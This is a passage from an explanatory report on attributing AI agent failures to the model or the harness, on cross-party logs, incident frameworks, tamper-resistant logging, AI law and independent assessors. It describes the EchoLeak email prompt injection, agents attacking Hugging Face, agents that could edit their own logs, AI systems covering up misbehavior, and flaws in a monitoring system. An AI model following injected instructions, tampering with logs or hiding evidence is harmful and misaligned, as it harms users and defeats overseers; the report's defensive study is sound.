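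In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) found that such effects failed to add up in 27.8% of episodes of simulated payment problems, where messages between financial systems could arrive late or disappear. In 70 episodes, Sharma planted two faults that could each cause the loss alone. Repairing one message at a time never identified the cause, but searching for the smallest set of messages to repair together always did. The agents were fixed programs, not language models, and the 27.8% depends on how Sharma generated the faults, so the rate for real agents is unknown.

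### The choice of replacement

The split also depends on what the team uses as a replacement. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested combinations of models and harnesses on six benchmarks. One of these, ClawMark, simulates office work over several days. These are some of its average scores out of 100, where higher is better:

| | Codex CLI | Pi CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
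| Kimi K2.7 | 11.96 | 11.93 | 70.36 |
| MiniMax M3 | 58.49 | 62.58 | 69.62 |

Kimi did very badly with Codex CLI. If MiniMax replaces the model and OpenCode replaces the harness, averaging over both orders of replacement attributes 34.8 points of the improvement to the harness and 22.9 to the model. With Pi CLI instead of OpenCode, the harness accounts for 2.0 points and the model for 48.6. Whether the same system's failure is attributed mainly to the harness or the model therefore depends on which replacement harness is used.

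To explain the gap, Zhang and colleagues examined responses in which Kimi planned an action in its reasoning but then produced neither a tool call nor visible text. These occurred in 6.75% of attempts with Codex CLI, 40.5% with Pi CLI and none with OpenCode. But the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others with the same harness, so the missing actions explain very little of the gap. Every Kimi run on Codex CLI also ended normally, so a monitor that checked only for crashes would have missed the problem.

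Harness effects are often much smaller than this. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), pass rates varied by 16.8 points across 12 models in one harness. They varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with GPT-5.5, and by 7.2 points across three harnesses with Claude Opus 4.7. This comparison is somewhat biased toward showing a larger effect for the model, because a range across 12 options tends to be wider than a range across three or five.

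Changing the harness can also change how an agent fails while barely changing its overall failure rate, so a team that compares only the totals can miss the harness's effect. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested a GLM model in two harnesses. In one, it acted too early in 66% of cases. In the other, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%, so the overall failure rates were nearly the same.

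Small effects also take many runs to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 10% in the first example, a team needs about 30 runs of each pair. For the difference between 10% and 8%, it needs about 3,200.

### Faults that clearly belong to the software

Many failures are much easier to assign to one side. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, March 2026) classifies 385 faults from 40 Python projects into 34 types. The largest of its four groups, with 155 faults, covers infrastructure such as software dependencies and error handling. Another 86 faults concern the agent's reasoning and control, 67 its context and memory, and 62 its tools and outside services. (These published counts add up to 370, not 385.) In one case that didn't involve a model, CrewAI wouldn't install on Windows because it needed a library that didn't support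 Windows.

Even the 48 faults in the category for interaction with language models are largely software mistakes, such as outdated API calls and wrong token counts. This is partly because the researchers sampled closed issues and merged code changes, so they were less likely to include failures that developers blamed on the model and left alone. Chen and colleagues also included unresolved reports, and developers had merged a harness fix for only a quarter of the bugs in their sample. The two studies therefore can't show what share of all agent failures comes from the harness.

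They do agree that failures often start where two components meet. In the March study, the most common cause was mismatched data formats (28.0%), for example when a model passes loosely structured output to code that requires a strict format. Of the 145 developers surveyed for the study, 83.8% said its classification covered the faults they had met. One wanted a clearer category for answers that look correct but are logically wrong. These are also the hardest faults to assign to the model or the harness from a bug report.

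### One owner for the repair

A practical objection is that a joint fault still needs one person to repair it. The bug reports support this. In 154 of the 255 agent-reactive bugs, developers either took no part or never decided where to make the repair. Users wrote harness fixes for 114 of the bugs, but developers merged fixes for only 43. If a report blames both sides, each team can reasonably wait for the other.

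A failure can have one owner even if it has more than one cause. The log can record both causes, while the repair goes to whichever team can make and test a change soonest. This works well in the first two-by-two example, because either team alone can bring failures down from 40% to 10%. In the second, a harness team working alone would reduce failures only from 40% to 38%, and might discard a change that was half of the solution. The owner therefore needs the authority to test both changes together.

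OpenAI can give one person that authority over Codex. A company that builds on someone else's model can't, so its own engineers have to be responsible for the repair even when the model broke the contract.

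## Who keeps the records, and who can check them?

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually has only part of the evidence when it investigates the agent's failures. The model provider has the tokens and server records, the company that runs the agent (the deployer) has the harness's state, and the owner of each outside tool has that tool's log. Any of them can delete its records without telling the others.

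### One refund in three logs

Suppose a retailer's support agent has to pay a customer $120, but the payment company sends $12,000. The retailer's harness attached the run's trace ID, `7f3a`, to both the model request and the payment call.

| Party | What its log contains | Its own ID | Link to `7f3a` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model wrote an amount of 120 | `req_91` | The harness saved `req_91` from the response |
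| Retailer | The harness converted dollars to cents and sent 12000 | `7f3a` | None needed |
| Payment company | It received 12000 and paid that many dollars | `refund_558` | Only if its server kept the trace ID |

Each log looks correct on its own. The model requested the right amount, the harness converted it following the payment company's old instructions, and the payment company paid the amount the harness sent. The retailer can see from all three logs that the harness and the payment company used different units, but it needs the history of the payment company's interface to find out when the unit changed and whether anyone announced it.

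The chain can break in several places. A gateway between the harness and the model may drop the trace ID. The payment company may start its own trace, but the retailer can still connect the two traces if it saved the company's full response, which contains the refund number. The provider also has to link `req_91` to the server and batch that handled the request, which the retailer can't look up itself.

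Records may also be deleted before anyone looks for them. An accountant might not find the overpayment until the end of the quarter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. After 30 days, the retailer may have a valid ID for a record that no longer exists.

### What an investigator would ask for

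Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators look for a chain of causes instead of a single mistake. They divide the causes of an AI incident into three classes:

- **System factors** are design and development choices, such as training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the harness.
- **Contextual factors** come from a particular use: the task, the tools and the information available.
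- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

One incident can involve outside content, the harness and the agent. When a web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the page contains the malicious text, the harness's input filter may be too weak to catch it, and the agent follows it.

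To test these explanations, Ezell and colleagues ask companies to put some records in every incident report and to keep more sensitive ones for investigators.

| Records | In the report | Kept and shared on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and each harness component, with times and IDs |
| System documentation | Exact model and system version, public documents, settings such as temperature | Training and design documents, and a log of changes to the model and harness |
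| Tool information | Version, abilities, instructions and access requirements | Each attempted call, its result and errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For severe incidents, they also want investigators to have access to the harness code and the model so they can reconstruct what happened. In the refund case, the tool's version and instructions would show the change from cents to dollars.

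Ezell and colleagues' case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent reveal confidential information. They couldn't tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's, or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Copilot's defenses.

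The framework is harder to apply to a harness fault, because one fault can fit all three of its classes. An example is the test run whose only failure was missing from the prompt because the harness had shortened the output. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a coding agent doesn't fix a bug because it can't see all the error messages, and attribute it to the harness, a system factor. But their contextual factors include agents that can't see all the logs from the code they run, and their cognitive errors include failing to notice relevant information.

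The framework allows some overlap between system and contextual factors, and investigators are advised to choose whichever class suggests the best fix. The overlap with cognitive errors matters more here, because a model that overlooked the failure should be judged differently from one that never received it. The full test output and the model's complete input would show which happened, and the framework includes both in the records to be kept. However, its table matching records to causes lists harness logs as useful only for system factors. An investigator who suspected the model and followed the table would skip the harness log, which is the log most likely to show that the model was not at fault.

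The framework also has no class for the serving stack, and its data requests don't explicitly include token IDs or log-probabilities. Its list of causes isn't meant to be complete, but an investigator who relied on it could easily mistake the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025 for a cognitive error.

### Why companies don't keep everything

Prompts contain customers' names, passwords and private source code, so every full log is another copy of this data to protect. Privacy rules for such data slowed Anthropic's 2025 investigation. Ezell and colleagues add that companies are unsure how documenting an incident affects their legal liability, which discourages them from recording much.

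Some customers sign zero-retention agreements, under which OpenAI or Anthropic stores none of their data unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may then be impossible, but suggest that strict rules on who qualifies could reduce incidents such as misuse. Those rules would do little to prevent harness faults, which careful customers also have. A zero-retention customer can save its own raw requests and responses, but the rendered tokens will probably be gone.

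A deployer may hold records of a model's reasoning that it can't read, such as Anthropic's encrypted thinking blocks. If the deployer kept those blocks and the provider kept the keys, the provider could in principle recover the reasoning after deleting its own copy.

Storage is a weaker excuse for not keeping records. Saving the 20 most likely tokens at each position, at eight bytes each, adds 1.6 megabytes to a run with 10,000 sampled tokens. At 100,000 such runs a day, a month of records takes up 4.8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Reading the records costs far more. METR estimated that its short study of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of tokens at API prices, mostly because AI agents did so much of the reading.

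Several partial remedies let a company keep useful evidence without keeping everything.

Redaction works best when it replaces each private value with a consistent label. Suppose the harness drops a digit from an account number. Masking every account number with the same row of asterisks would hide the error, but labeling the original `ACCOUNT_1` and the altered version `ACCOUNT_2` would let the reader see that the number changed.

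**Hashing** lets a provider delete a request and still check a copy that the customer kept. Where the contract allows it, a provider could do this even for a zero-retention customer. But a plain hash doesn't protect short secrets. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values, and a graphics card can try them all in about a second. Including a key in the hash calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

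**Keeping full records only for flagged runs** saves space and reduces privacy risk, but like tail sampling, it misses silent errors. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing everything for an initial period and extending that period if someone needs to investigate. They would also keep logs longer where mistakes are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

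**Consent at the time of a report** lets engineers read the relevant session without opening everyone else's. OpenAI's feedback form lets users include a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the logs. Ezell and colleagues would also let users volunteer details of their own machines, such as installed libraries and the permissions they granted. Those details could have revealed much sooner that Codex was deleting library paths. But a user can't consent on behalf of other people whose emails are in the transcript.

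### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A coding agent often runs with its user's permissions, so it can edit any log the user can. The harness should send each entry to another machine immediately, using a credential that allows it to add entries but not change or delete them.

Linking the entries with hashes makes later changes visible. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. An agent with control of the whole log could recalculate every later hash. To catch this, the harness can regularly send the newest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor. Neither step detects an entry that was false when the harness wrote it, as with the status file in Wu's assistant.

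In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat observability tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. Later that month it reported that two researchers had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

An agent's explanation of its actions is weak evidence, even when the agent has no incentive to deceive. If a developer asks why the agent repeated an edit, the model writes a new answer from whatever is in its context. If compaction removed the first edit from that context, the model has no record of the removal and may give a made-up reason. Reasoning written before the action is better evidence, but Ezell and colleagues point out that it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Both kinds of explanation are useful for deciding which tool results to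 check first.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they don't apply yet. High-risk AI systems, which don't include ordinary coding agents, will have to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or deploy them will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

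The Act mostly describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system. It lists specific log contents only for certain biometric systems. Technical standards could add detail, but only one, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*.

The Act's incident rules would help preserve evidence. The provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident, and can't alter the system in a way that might affect later analysis of the causes before telling the authorities. These duties are outside the postponed chapter, so formally they have applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, which are defined in that chapter, so they probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

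The most capable general-purpose models have separate rules, which already apply. Their providers must report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the code that calls for a root cause analysis and the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". The final code also calls for a root cause analysis. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring attribution, but a company that kept few logs can reconstruct little. The duty also falls on the model provider, which may not have the harness's records.

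California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws concern severe incidents, so neither would cover the retailer's refund, and neither specifies which logs of an agent's run a developer must keep.

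None of these laws clearly requires records good enough to distinguish a model fault from a harness fault. A log of tool names, times and error codes might satisfy the AI Act's general wording, but Shah and Kathrotia's experiment suggests that investigators could rarely find the faulty step from such a log.

### What outside assessors can see

Some outside assessors now have access to evidence that customers never receive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*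 (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require some redactions.

Those redactions can remove a lot of evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know how much evidence they can't check.

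This matters most when METR and the company disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) also assessed the five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and judged that publishing those passages wouldn't have told the public much more about the risk.

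In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An assessor needs more than logs to find a cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. In its study of the Hugging Face attack, METR couldn't query the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had restricted access to the model after the incident. METR therefore couldn't edit the model's transcripts and rerun them, which Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

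Developers can share a model's hidden reasoning more easily with an assessor than with the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

These arrangements are for assessing risks at the laboratories and won't help a retailer find out who caused a $12,000 refund. The retailer has to ask the model provider and the payment company for their records. It is more likely to get them if its contracts already require both companies to save its trace IDs, keep the logs for longer than an accounting quarter and stop deleting them when it reports a problem.
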